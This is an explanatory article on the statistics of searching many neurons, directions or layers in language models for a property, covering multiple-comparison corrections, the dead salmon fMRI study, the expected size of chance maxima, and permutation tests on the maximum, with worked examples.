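# Searching over many directions, neurons and layers, and the null distribution of the maximum

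## What is searched, and what a null distribution is

Interpretability research studies how neural networks work inside, and much of it consists of searching. A language model of ordinary size has hundreds of thousands of internal parts. To find where the model represents some property of its input, such as whether a sentence is true or a film review is favourable, a researcher usually scores every part by how closely it follows the property and reports the one with the best score. With so many scores, some will be high by luck, and the highest is the most likely to have been raised by it. To interpret the best score, the researcher therefore needs to know how high it would have been if there had been nothing to find. Brain-imaging researchers worked out much of the answer before the question came up for language models.

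### The parts of a model

A language model splits a text prompt into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those the previous layer produced. These intermediate numbers, called activations, change with the prompt. Anyone who has the model's weights can record all of them, so searching them takes little effort.

A neuron is one position in a layer's list of numbers. For a given token it has one activation. (Some researchers keep the word for the units in one particular sub-block of a layer; for counting purposes the looser sense will do.)

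A direction is a sum of a layer's neuron activations, each multiplied by a fixed weight, which gives one number per token. A single neuron is the special case where that neuron has weight 1 and all the others have weight 0. A layer has a fixed number of neurons but infinitely many directions, so a search over directions has many more candidates than a search over neurons.

An attention head is a part of a layer that moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes how much weight to give the others and passes along a mixture of their contents in those proportions. A layer typically has a few dozen heads.

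A probe is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher fits to activations to read out a property. If a probe can tell true sentences from false ones using only the activations of layer 15, then layer 15 contains the information needed to distinguish them. But a probe can pick up a property that the network never uses, as Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*.

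Any of these can be a candidate in a search, and so can a whole layer or a pair of layers. The search is the entire procedure of scoring every candidate and reporting the best.

### An example with 131,072 candidates

Suppose a researcher has 200 prompts, 100 of them sarcastic and 100 not. Her model has 32 layers of 4,096 neurons each, or 131,072 neurons. She records every neuron's activation at the last token of every prompt, which gives her a table with 200 rows and 131,072 columns. She labels each prompt 1 if it is sarcastic and 0 if it is not, then computes the correlation between each neuron's 200 activations and the 200 labels. The example is invented, but the model's sizes are close to those of a common open model.

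With half the prompts in each group the correlation has a simple form:

*r* = (mean activation with the property − mean activation without it) / (2*s*)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the neuron's activations over all 200 prompts. A correlation of 0.5 therefore means that the averages of the two groups lie one standard deviation apart. The correlation is this search's statistic, the number it computes for each candidate. In another search the statistic might be a probe's accuracy or a measure of similarity between two layers.

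The null hypothesis for a single neuron is that its activation has nothing to do with the property. Even if this is true, the neuron's correlation with the label will not be exactly zero, because its average activation will differ slightly between the two groups of prompts by chance. The correlation will also vary a little from one set of 200 prompts to the next. The null distribution is the spread of values that the statistic takes when the null hypothesis is true. For a correlation over 200 prompts, it is close to a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1/√199, or about 0.07. For the accuracy of a probe that guesses on 200 fresh prompts, it has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points.

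Sometimes the null distribution is known from theory, as it is here if the activations are not too oddly distributed. Otherwise the researcher can build one, for instance by shuffling the labels many times and recomputing the correlation after each shuffle.

The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a statistic at least as extreme as the one observed. In the example, a correlation of 0.139 in either direction has a p-value of 0.05, and a correlation of 0.231 has a p-value of 0.001. Because the calculation assumes the null hypothesis, the p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, though people often read it that way.

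A standard of 0.05 is tolerable for one neuron that the researcher picked in advance, because a neuron unrelated to the property will pass only one time in twenty. But she has 131,072 neurons. If none of them is related to the property, about 6,550 will still have p below 0.05, and the largest correlation among them will be far above 0.139.

The activations of neurons in a layer are often correlated. The count will still average about 6,550 over many sets of prompts, but it will vary more from set to set, because correlated neurons tend to pass or fail together. One set may give far fewer than 6,550 and the next far more.

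A somewhat stricter threshold does not help much either. At p below 0.001, the researcher still expects 131 neurons to pass by chance, and any of them would look convincing if shown alone in a figure.

### Two ways to count the errors

With many candidates, there is more than one error rate to control. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive among all the candidates. In the example, with the threshold at 0.05, it is nearly 1. If the neurons were independent, the chance that none of the 131,072 would pass is about 10^-2920.

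The oldest way to lower the family-wise rate is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of candidates. Here a neuron would need a p-value below 0.05/131,072, or about 0.0000004. The chance that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, so the correction keeps the family-wise rate at or below 5% however the neurons depend on one another. When many candidates carry much the same information, the correction is stricter than necessary, and the researcher may miss a neuron with a real effect.

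The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the candidates that the researcher declares significant. The usual way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is no bigger than 0.05 × *k*/*m*, and declare the first *k* candidates significant. The threshold loosens as findings accumulate. Say that 1,000 neurons pass in the example. The cut-off is then 0.05 × 1,000/131,072, or about 0.00038, and at that cut-off luck alone would supply about 50 neurons out of 131,072, which is 5% of the 1,000 declared. (The original guarantee needs the tests to be independent, or dependent only in certain ways.)

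Which rate to use depends on the claim. If a researcher wants a list of neurons for further study and can tolerate a few false positives, the false discovery rate is the sensible choice and will find more. She needs the family-wise rate if she wants to claim she has found *the* sarcasm neuron, because one false positive is enough to invalidate that claim. The two rates are equal when there is nothing to find, because every discovery is then false and the expected share of false discoveries is just the chance of making any discovery.

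### The dead salmon

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures a blood-oxygen-dependent signal in tens of thousands of small cubes of the head, or voxels, while the subject performs a task. The standard analysis runs a separate test on each voxel. *The Statistical Analysis of fMRI Data* (2009), a review of the field's methods, reports up to 100,000 tests in a typical experiment. This is the same search as in the example, with voxels in place of neurons.

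In early 2008 the psychologist Craig Bennett was helping his co-adviser George Wolford with a talk on this problem. According to Bennett's blog, as reproduced by Stanford Law School, the two were discussing false positives in scans of inanimate test objects when Bennett suggested running a scan of a dead salmon through his usual software. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) reported the outcome on a poster, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, and then in a journal article of the same name.

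The fish was about 18 inches long, weighed 3.8 pounds and, according to the article by Bennett, Baird and colleagues, "was not alive at the time of scanning". They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to determine what emotion each person was feeling. The article reports a 5.8-minute scan with 48 photographs in twelve blocks, each with ten seconds of pictures and twelve of rest. The poster reports fifteen photographs and a 5.5-minute scan. The article's twelve blocks total less than four and a half minutes, which doesn't match its reported scan time, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the statistics.

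For each voxel, the researchers compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest. They counted a voxel as active if its p-value was below 0.001 and it belonged to a cluster of at least three such voxels. Of the 8,064 voxels searched, 16 passed. One cluster, of 81 cubic millimetres, lay inside the salmon's brain cavity, and the article mentions a smaller one in the spinal column.

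On average, about eight of 8,064 voxels pass a threshold of 0.001 by chance. The 16 found are twice that number, but the excess probably isn't evidence of a real effect. The researchers had smoothed the images, as is usual, so neighbouring voxels shared noise and false positives came in clumps, which makes the count erratic. They also didn't correct for the similarity between successive images, which tends to make p-values too small.

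Then they repeated the comparison with two corrections, Benjamini–Hochberg to control the false discovery rate and Gaussian random field theory to control the family-wise error rate. Random field theory estimates how smooth the images are and uses that to calculate how high a peak to expect from equally smooth noise. No voxel was significant with either rate controlled at 0.05, or when they relaxed both to 0.25.

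Bennett and colleagues were criticizing the practice of reporting fMRI results without correcting for multiple comparisons. They reviewed the 2008 fMRI studies in several journals and found that in *NeuroImage*, for example, 193 of 260 had corrected. At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 presenters had. Many of the others relied on a stricter threshold and a minimum cluster size, as the salmon analysis did before correction. The objection is that researchers use the same cut-off whether they search 15,000 voxels or 45,000, and it cannot be right for both. The article also cites simulations in which a threshold of 0.005 and a minimum of ten voxels produced "significant" clusters in pure noise almost every time.

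People regularly cite the dead salmon study as proof that fMRI is unreliable, when its point was that the ordinary corrections work. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, blame much of this misreading on the article's only picture of the results, which shows the salmon's apparent brain activity before correction. Only the text reports that none remained afterwards. The original data have gone missing, so they scanned another dead salmon, this time with a flashing checkerboard, and again found apparent activity before correction and none after. They add that a cluster of noise can also survive correction. This must happen sometimes, because with a family-wise error rate of 5%, about one dead salmon in twenty will still show some activity.

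### The same search in an untrained network

Méloux and colleagues took their title from the fish and did a similar experiment on a language model. They used BERT, which Google released in 2018, but with random weights and no training. They ran 300 film reviews through it. In each layer they computed the principal components of the activations, which are the direction along which the activations vary most, the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Then they correlated each component in each layer with the sentiment of the reviews, favourable or unfavourable.

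Without a correction, this search returns pairs of layer and component whose correlation with sentiment is statistically significant. With 300 reviews, a correlation of 0.11 is enough for a p-value of 0.05, and about one pair in twenty will reach that by chance. A researcher who did not know that the weights were random could pick the strongest pair and write that its layer represents sentiment along that component.

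Méloux and colleagues call this the easy case because a standard correction for multiple comparisons deals with it. They do not expect the correlations to survive one but, unlike Bennett's group with the salmon, they do not report a corrected run. Their expectation is reasonable, though some of the correlations could be real, if weak and uninteresting. Favourable and unfavourable reviews use different words, and random weights scramble those words without erasing them. In another experiment, the same researchers found that much information about parts of speech survives a pass through random layers. With enough reviews, a real correlation will pass any correction for the number of candidates, even if training had nothing to do with it, so the paper also tests probes on trained networks against probes on untrained ones.

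## How large the best of many chance results gets

Suppose that no neuron in the researcher's model has anything to do with sarcasm. The largest of her 131,072 correlations will still have an absolute value of about 0.32 on average. If she had tested only one neuron, a correlation of that size would have a p-value of about four in a million. To calculate the average size of the largest correlation, she needs to know how many neurons she searched and how quickly the chance of a correlation for one neuron falls as the correlation gets larger.

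### The union bound

Write *p*(*c*) for the probability that one unrelated neuron reaches a correlation of *c* or more, in either direction. Adding up the separate chances, as the Bonferroni correction does, gives a ceiling for the largest of *m* correlations:

P(largest |*r*| ≥ *c*) ≤ *m* × *p*(*c*)

Statisticians call this the union bound. Its right-hand side is also the expected number of neurons that reach *c* by chance. With 200 prompts and 131,072 neurons, that number is about 2 at a correlation of 0.30, 0.05 at 0.35 and 0.0006 at 0.40. The bound is useless at 0.30 because a probability can never exceed 1.

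The bound is nearly exact for *c* of 0.35 or more if the neurons are independent. Brainder's *Why the maximum statistic?*, a blog post on brain imaging, gives the exact formula for that case. The largest score stays below *c* only if every score does, so the chance that it reaches *c* is 1 − (1 − *p*(*c*))^*m*. At *c* = 0.35, the formula gives 4.8% and the bound gives 4.9%.

The typical maximum lies a little lower. *Bounding the Maximum of Dependent Random Variables* (Hartigan, 2013) starts from a classical result about the best of *m* independent scores. If *p* is the p-value of the best score and *m* is large, −ln(*m* × *p*) nearly follows the Gumbel distribution, whatever the statistic. That distribution has a mean of 0.577, so *m* × *p* is typically about e^−0.577, or 0.56. The best of 131,072 neurons therefore has a p-value near 0.56/131,072, which is the four in a million above. Over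 200 prompts, the correlation with that p-value is 0.32, and in nine searches out of ten the largest correlation will fall between 0.29 and 0.35. If the researcher searches only one layer of 4,096 neurons, the typical largest correlation is 0.27.

These figures assume that activations follow a bell curve. This matters more here than for a single test, because the calculation depends on events with a probability of a few in a million, and a small departure from the bell curve can change such small probabilities several-fold.

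### The square root of twice the logarithm

Many statistics have a null distribution close to normal. As a rule of thumb, the expected maximum of *m* such scores is √(2 ln *m*) standard deviations above the mean. The probability that a normal score lies more than *z* standard deviations above its mean is very roughly e^(−*z*²/2). Setting *m* × e^(−*z*²/2) equal to 1 and solving for *z* gives the rule.

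The rule also gives an upper bound on the average maximum, even if the scores are not independent. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) includes a short proof, which starts with *m* normal scores with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and any positive number δ.

1. The exponential e^(δ × max) is one of the *m* terms e^(δ × score), so it is no bigger than their sum.
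2. Each of those terms has an average of e^(σ²δ²/2), so the average of e^(δ × max) is at most *m* × e^(σ²δ²/2).
3. Because the exponential curves upwards, δ times the average maximum is at most the logarithm of the average in step 2. Dividing by δ, the average maximum is at most (ln *m*)/δ + σ²δ/2.
4. This is smallest when δ = √(2 ln *m*)/σ, and there it equals σ√(2 ln *m*).

As an estimate the rule runs high, because the normal tail is thinner than e^(−*z*²/2). *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper about random walks on networks, quotes the standard correction for independent scores:

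average maximum ≈ √(2 ln *m*) − (ln ln *m* + ln 4π − 2γ) / √(8 ln *m*)

where γ is 0.577, the same constant as before. For ten scores the rule of thumb gives 2.15 standard deviations, the corrected formula 1.63, and the true average is 1.54. For 131,072 scores the three values are 4.85, 4.46 and 4.44. The rule is still 9% too high with more than a hundred thousand candidates, and the excess shrinks very slowly after that. For a quick calculation there is also an empirical fit, (0.2069 ln ln *m* + 0.942)⁴, which *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives for *m* from 2 to 100 million. It yields 1.54 and 4.45.

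The results above are for the largest score of one sign. The sarcasm search accepts correlations of either sign, so the researcher is in effect taking the largest of 262,144 scores, the correlations and their negatives. The average maximum is then 4.59 standard deviations, or 0.325 when multiplied by 0.071, the standard deviation of one correlation. The exact answer is slightly lower, at 0.318, because a correlation cannot exceed 1 and its distribution has a thinner tail than the normal distribution.

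### More candidates and more prompts

The average largest chance correlation depends on the number of candidates and the number of prompts as follows, for independent candidates with normal activations.

| Candidates | 50 prompts | 200 prompts | 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 4,096 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 131,072 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

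The numbers grow slowly down each column because they depend on *m* only through the square root of its logarithm. Doubling the neurons from 131,072 to 262,144 raises the expected maximum by about 0.01. The numbers fall much faster along each row, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of prompts. The researcher can halve the expected maximum by collecting 800 prompts instead of 200. To get the same reduction by searching fewer neurons, she would have to cut her list from 131,072 to about 25.

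This helps her, since prompts are usually easy to add. But a large search over a small set of prompts is nearly worthless. With 50 prompts, she should expect a largest correlation of 0.60 even if the model contains nothing of interest. In genetics, the usual example in statistics, the samples are patients, and researchers can't add more at will. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) reports a simulation of this situation, with 60 observations and either 800 or 6,400 unrelated variables, repeated 1,000 times. The largest correlation with the first variable was higher with 6,400 variables. By the calculation used here, the averages should be 0.42 with 800 variables and 0.48 with 6,400.

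If the number of observations stays fixed while the number of variables grows without limit, the largest chance correlation approaches 1, as *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) points out. The normal approximation becomes inaccurate well before that, but a formula derived from geometry remains accurate.

### The nearest of many random vectors

The cosine similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Interpretability researchers use it to compare directions. For example, someone who has found a direction for sarcasm may search a long list of other directions for the one most similar to it, which is another way of picking the best of many results.

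A correlation is itself a cosine. Subtract the mean from a neuron's 200 activations and from the 200 labels, and the correlation is the cosine similarity of the two resulting lists. Zhang (2015), in *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection*, uses this to treat both searches as one problem: given *m* points on a sphere and one more point placed at random, how close is the nearest? For *m* unit vectors in *d* dimensions the largest cosine, ignoring sign, is about

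√(1 − *m*^(−2/(*d*−1)))

and 200 prompts play the part of 199 dimensions. When ln *m* is small compared with *d*, this reduces to √(2 ln *m* / *d*), the rule of thumb again, since a random cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√*d*.

In 4,096 dimensions that standard deviation is 0.016. Among 131,072 random unit vectors, the nearest to a fixed vector has a cosine of about 0.07 (the short formula gives 0.076). A cosine of 0.2 would therefore be far larger than expected by chance, even though it looks weak. In 50 dimensions, the largest cosine among the same number of random vectors is about 0.59. In 10 dimensions, the short formula gives 1.54, which is impossible because a cosine can't exceed 1. Zhang's formula gives 0.96, close to the true average of 0.95.

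Zhang explains the change by counting orthants, the regions into which the coordinate axes divide a space (four quadrants in a plane, eight octants in three dimensions). Ten-dimensional space has 1,024 orthants, so 131,072 random vectors average 128 per orthant, and any given vector is bound to have another near it. In 4,096 dimensions, there are far more orthants than vectors, so almost all orthants are empty.

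The relevant *d* may be much smaller than the length of the vectors. If a layer's directions mostly lie in a few dozen of its 4,096 dimensions, chance cosines will be closer to those expected in 50 dimensions than in 4,096.

### The Bonferroni threshold and overlapping candidates

In the example, the union bound equals 0.05 at a correlation of 0.35, so 0.35 is the Bonferroni threshold. The threshold for a neuron chosen in advance is 0.139. If the neurons are independent, the Bonferroni threshold is almost exact, because their largest chance correlation exceeds 0.35 in just under 5% of searches.

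The correction also works for confidence intervals. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on measuring how well an explanation of a model predicts the effect of interventions on it, considers a researcher who scans *K* components and picks the best-looking one. If she allows a total error probability of δ, the simplest correction is to allow each component's interval an error probability of δ/*K*. The paper recommends publishing the uncorrected estimates beside the corrected intervals, so that readers can see how much difference correcting for the selection makes. By the arithmetic above, the difference is moderate, since going from one candidate to 131,072 raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 5.1 standard deviations on the normal scale.

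But neurons are not independent, and neurons in adjacent layers are especially alike. In most language models each layer adds its output to what it received, so the value at a given position in layer 15 is close to the value at that position in layer 14. In the extreme case where all 32 layers are exact copies, the researcher has searched only 4,096 different neurons, and the right threshold is 0.30. If she uses 0.35, she will miss a real neuron with a correlation of 0.32, and her family-wise error rate will be about 0.16% instead of the 5% she intended.

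The candidates in real models lie somewhere between being copies of one another and being independent. Their effective number is the number of independent candidates whose maximum would behave like the maximum of the actual, overlapping ones. If researchers knew it, they could divide 0.05 by it to set the significance threshold for each candidate. For normal scores, the paper on random walks notes that independence is asymptotically the worst case for the expected maximum, so the full count is the safe choice when the effective number is unknown.

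One number seldom describes the whole distribution of the maximum. Suppose there are 131,072 normal scores, and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. Each score is the sum of a part that all of them share and a part of its own, so, as Hartigan notes for this kind of dependence, the maximum is the shared part plus the maximum of the independent parts. Its average is 3.14 standard deviations, about what 700 independent scores would give. Its 95th percentile, which matters for a test, is 4.35, about what 7,500 independent scores would give. The "effective number" of independent scores therefore differs by a factor of about ten depending on whether the researcher matches the average or the 95th percentile, and calculating either effective number requires knowing the exact pattern of dependence.

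*Controlling the familywise error rate in functional neuroimaging* (2003), a review of ways to threshold brain images, also reports limits to finding an equivalent number of independent tests. In its simulations and real datasets, refined versions of Bonferroni improved little on the original. The permutation test, which takes the dependence between tests directly from the data, did substantially better than random field theory when images were not very smooth and samples were small.

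Overlap sometimes hardly matters. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, simulated 1,000 variables, first all independent and then with 500 of them correlated at 0.8 with one another. The distribution of the largest chance correlation did not depend very strongly on this overlap. The other 500 variables were still independent, so the effective number was at least 500. The expected maximum grows roughly as the square root of log *m*, so halving *m* from 1,000 to 500 lowers it by only about 6%. Overlap has to be very extensive, as with 32 near-copies of one layer, before it moves the threshold much.

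### Why larger models get better best scores

Suppose the researcher repeats her search on a smaller model with 12 layers of 768 neurons, or 9,216 in all. If neither model represents sarcasm, the best neuron will have a correlation of about 0.28 in the smaller model and 0.32 in the larger one. Because she uses the same 200 prompts, this difference comes entirely from the number of neurons searched, though she might mistake it for evidence that sarcasm neurons become sharper as models grow.

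Deeper and wider models both give a search more candidates. When the candidates are pairs of layers from two models, their number is the product of the two depths, so comparing two 12-layer models gives 144 candidates and comparing two 48-layer models gives 2,304. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that this growth has distorted published claims about model similarity. They accept that neighbouring layers overlap, which reduces the effective number of comparisons, but still expect the best score to rise with depth.

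The problem also affects sparse autoencoders, networks trained to re-express a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry, called a latent, will represent something a person can recognise. They choose the dictionary's size, which sets *m*. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the example of someone who searches a dictionary of 32,000 latents for sentiment and finds hundreds that seem related to it. The paper warns that most may be false positives. Whether they are depends on the threshold. Finding hundreds would mean little at a p-value threshold of 0.01, where chance alone would produce about 320, but chance would produce only about three at 0.0001.

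*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found the latent that best matched each human-labelled concept, then averaged the match scores over concepts. For untrained autoencoders, this average rose with the number of latents in the dictionary, which the paper attributes to the greater chance of spurious correlations. It therefore compares dictionaries of different sizes by their difference from the untrained score. Two designs, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, peaked at 512 and 256 latents, respectively, and did worse at larger sizes.

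Subtracting an untrained baseline is a sensible correction, but the baseline does not measure luck alone. An untrained autoencoder's latents are random mixtures of a trained network's activations, and some of those mixtures will carry real information about a concept. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain one, so part of the rise in the best score with dictionary size may be real signal that training the autoencoder did not create. The difference also has no error rate. A trained dictionary can beat one untrained dictionary by a small margin through luck, so a researcher judging the margin needs to know how much the best untrained score varies across random dictionaries.

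## The permutation test on the maximum

The thresholds calculated so far assume that neurons are independent and that their activations follow a bell curve. The researcher can avoid both assumptions by measuring the largest chance correlation on her own data. She shuffles the labels among the prompts, reruns the whole search and records the best score. After a thousand rounds, she has a thousand best scores produced by chance, and she can see where her real best score falls among them.

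*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) traces the permutation test to Fisher in 1935, who assumed that one would go through every possible reordering of the data. It credits Dwass with the use of a random sample of reorderings in 1957. Westfall and Young's 1993 book on resampling applied the method to many tests at once. *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (2002), a primer on the method, credits Holmes and colleagues with bringing it into brain imaging in 1996.

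### The procedure

For the sarcasm search, the test has five steps.

1. Correlate every neuron with the real labels and record the largest absolute correlation, *M*₀.
2. Shuffle the 200 labels among the prompts and leave the activations alone. There are still 100 ones and 100 zeros, but they now sit on arbitrary prompts.
3. Correlate every neuron with the shuffled labels, using the same shuffled list for all 131,072 neurons, and record the largest absolute correlation, *M*₁.
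4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh shuffles until there are *B* null maxima, *M*₁ to *M*_B.
5. Compute *p* = (1 + number of null maxima at least as large as *M*₀) / (*B* + 1).

If *B* is 999 and 12 of the null maxima are at least as large as the real one, *p* is 13/1,000, or 0.013.

Each round must repeat every step the researcher took to reach her real best score. If she tried three token positions and kept the best, each shuffle must try all three. Because she accepted correlations in either direction, she must also take the maximum of the absolute values after each shuffle. *Controlling the familywise error rate in widefield optical neuroimaging of functional connectivity*, a paper on imaging mouse brains, notes that this step is easy to get wrong.

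### Six prompts and three neurons

We can work through a small search by hand, with three neurons and six prompts, of which prompts 1, 2 and 3 are sarcastic. To keep the arithmetic simple, each neuron's activations are the numbers 1 to 6 in some order.

| Neuron | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Prompt 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
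| C | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1 |

The researcher is looking for a neuron that is more active on sarcastic prompts, so the search is one-sided. A neuron's score is the sum of its activations on the three prompts labelled sarcastic. Because each neuron's six activations add up to 21, ranking neurons by this sum gives the same order as ranking them by correlation. Neuron A has the best score, 15, which is the maximum possible.

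There are only 20 ways to choose which three of six prompts carry the sarcastic label, so she can go through all of them instead of shuffling the labels at random.

| Prompts labelled sarcastic | A | B | C | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1, 2, 3 (real)** | 15 | 13 | 12 | **15** |
| 1, 2, 4 | 11 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| 1, 2, 5 | 13 | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| 1, 2, 6 | 12 | 11 | 9 | 12 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 10 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
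| 1, 3, 5 | 12 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 11 | 14 | 10 | 14 |
| 1, 4, 5 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| 1, 4, 6 | 7 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| 1, 5, 6 | 9 | 13 | 12 | 13 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 12 | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| 2, 3, 5 | 14 | 11 | 13 | 14 |
| 2, 3, 6 | 13 | 10 | 8 | 13 |
| 2, 4, 5 | 10 | 7 | 11 | 11 |
| 2, 4, 6 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| 2, 5, 6 | 11 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| 3, 4, 6 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| 3, 5, 6 | 10 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
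| 4, 5, 6 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |

Neuron A scores 15 only in the row for the real labelling, so its own p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. A researcher who had picked neuron A in advance could report that. But this researcher picked it because it had the highest score, so the p-value should come from the last column. There, 15 occurs twice, once for the real labelling and once for the labelling 1, 3, 5, where neurons B and C both score 15. The corrected p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

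A Bonferroni correction for three neurons would multiply 0.05 by 3 and give 0.15. The permutation test gives a lower figure because neurons B and C respond to much the same prompts and reach their top score under the same labelling, so together they add only one labelling that gives a maximum of 15.

If the search had also accepted neurons that are less active on sarcastic prompts, each labelling would tie with its mirror image (1, 2, 3 with 4, 5, 6, and so on). Phipson and Smyth point out that a two-sided test with equal groups has only half as many distinct outcomes as labellings, which leaves ten here. Neuron A's own p-value would be 0.10 and the corrected one 0.20, and no result could have a p-value below 0.10. Four prompts against four is the smallest balanced design that can give a p-value below 0.05. With 100 against 100 there are about 9 × 10^58 labellings, and the limit no longer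 matters.

### Why the p-value is valid

The null hypothesis is that the activations of all the neurons, taken together, are independent of the labels. If so, the prompts are exchangeable, meaning that the data are exactly as probable with the labels shuffled as with the original labels.

1. Hold the table of activations fixed. If the null hypothesis is true, the 100 sarcastic labels could as easily have fallen on any other 100 prompts. The real labelling is then a random draw from all possible labellings, each equally probable.
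2. A shuffle also produces a random draw from all possible labellings, each equally probable, and the result does not depend on what the real labelling was.
3. So the researcher has *B* + 1 draws of the same kind. If she handed them to a colleague in mixed order, the colleague could not tell which was the real one.
4. The search turns each labelling into a maximum by the same calculation. *M*₀ is therefore as likely to be the largest of the *B* + 1 maxima as any other, as likely to be the second largest, and so on. The chance that it is among the top *k* is *k*/(*B* + 1).
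5. The p-value is 0.05 or less only if *M*₀ is in the top 5% of the list. With *B* = 999, that means the top 50 of 1,000, and the chance of it is 5%.

Ties can only make the test stricter, because the formula counts a null maximum equal to *M*₀ against the researcher.

This argument isn't specific to neurons. It would work for any procedure that takes in labels and returns one number, regardless of the shape of the activations, the number of candidates or how much they overlap. It does require step 1, however. If prompts come in matched pairs, or in groups from the same source, free shuffling may not be valid, and the researcher then has to restrict the shuffling or choose another null.

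### The added 1

Many people compute the p-value as *b*/*B*, the plain share of null maxima that are at least as large as the real one. Phipson and Smyth found this in much published genetics work and in software, and they show that it is wrong in a specific way. If the null hypothesis is true, *b* is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to *B*. The probability that *b*/*B* is at or below a threshold α is therefore

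(⌊*B*α⌋ + 1) / (*B* + 1)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, this comes to 2/21, so a test that is supposed to have a 5% error rate has one of 9.5%. With 1,000 shuffles it is 5.09%, and for a single test of the maximum nobody would notice.

It matters much more for researchers who calculate a separate permutation p-value for each candidate and correct for multiple testing afterwards. Phipson and Smyth give an example with 30,000 genes and 1,000 shuffles. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 of them will score higher on the real data than in any shuffle and get a p-value of exactly zero. No correction can remove these, since zero times 30,000 is zero. In the sarcasm search, about 131 neurons would get a p-value of zero this way.

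The 1 in the formula counts the real labelling, which belongs in the list because it is one more draw from the same distribution if the null hypothesis is true. Equivalently, *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) explains that the plain proportion becomes correct once the unshuffled labels are added to the list of random ones.

The formula is exact when every shuffle gives a different value and none reproduces the real labelling. Random shuffles can repeat, which makes the formula slightly too cautious in small samples. With five observations in each group and 100 random shuffles, none as extreme as the real data, the formula gives a p-value of 0.0099, while Phipson and Smyth calculate an exact value of 0.0080.

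The smallest p-value the formula can return is 1/(*B* + 1). A researcher who ran 999 shuffles and saw none reach her real maximum should report 0.001, not zero or "p < 0.001".

### One shuffle for all the neurons

When the researcher shuffles the labels, each prompt keeps its whole row of 131,072 activations. Two neurons that tend to be high on the same prompts stay correlated, and a shuffled labelling that favours one tends to favour the other. The null distribution of the maximum therefore accounts for the dependence between neurons, and the researcher doesn't have to model it. Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2016), in *Non-Parametric Combination and Related Permutation Tests for Neuroimaging*, call these synchronised permutations and state that only the observations, not the tests, must be exchangeable.

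If she reshuffled the labels separately for each neuron, she would destroy the overlap, and the null maxima would be those of independent neurons. In the small example, the chance that at least one of three independently shuffled neurons scores 15 is 1 − (19/20)³, or 0.14, which is close to Bonferroni's 0.15 and above the correct 0.10. In the extreme case from the last section, where all 32 layers are copies of one another, her threshold would again be 0.35 instead of the correct 0.30. This mistake usually makes her miss real findings and seldom produces false ones.

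A worse mistake is to compare each neuron only with its own shuffles and then report the winner. Suppose the best correlation in the real search is 0.32, a typical maximum under chance. The researcher shuffles the labels for that one neuron 999 times and gets correlations with a standard deviation of 0.07. Almost certainly none comes near 0.32, so she reports a p-value of 0.001. She would get this result nearly every time she searched a model with no sarcasm neurons. Against the null maxima, the same 0.32 has a p-value of about one half if the neurons are independent. Brainder explains that a reference distribution other than that of the maximum doesn't account for the chance that some other candidate would have scored higher still.

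### A corrected p-value for every neuron

The null maxima can also be used to test neurons other than the top-scoring one. *Accelerated estimation and permutation inference for ACE modeling*, a brain-imaging paper that gives the usual formulas, defines the corrected p-value of any candidate as the share of maxima, including the real one, that equal or exceed that candidate's score. With 1,000 maxima in total, the threshold for a family-wise error rate of 5% is the 51st largest, and every neuron that scores above it is significant.

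*Power and Stability Properties of Resampling-Based Multiple Testing Procedures* calls this the single-step max-T procedure and attributes it to Westfall and Young. A step-down version works through the neurons from best to worst. It compares the best neuron with the maxima over all neurons, the second best with the maxima over all neurons except the best, and so on. No neuron can have a lower p-value than one ranked above it. In the small example, the two versions give these results.

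| Neuron | Score | Own p-value | Corrected, single-step | Corrected, step-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 13 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| C | 12 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

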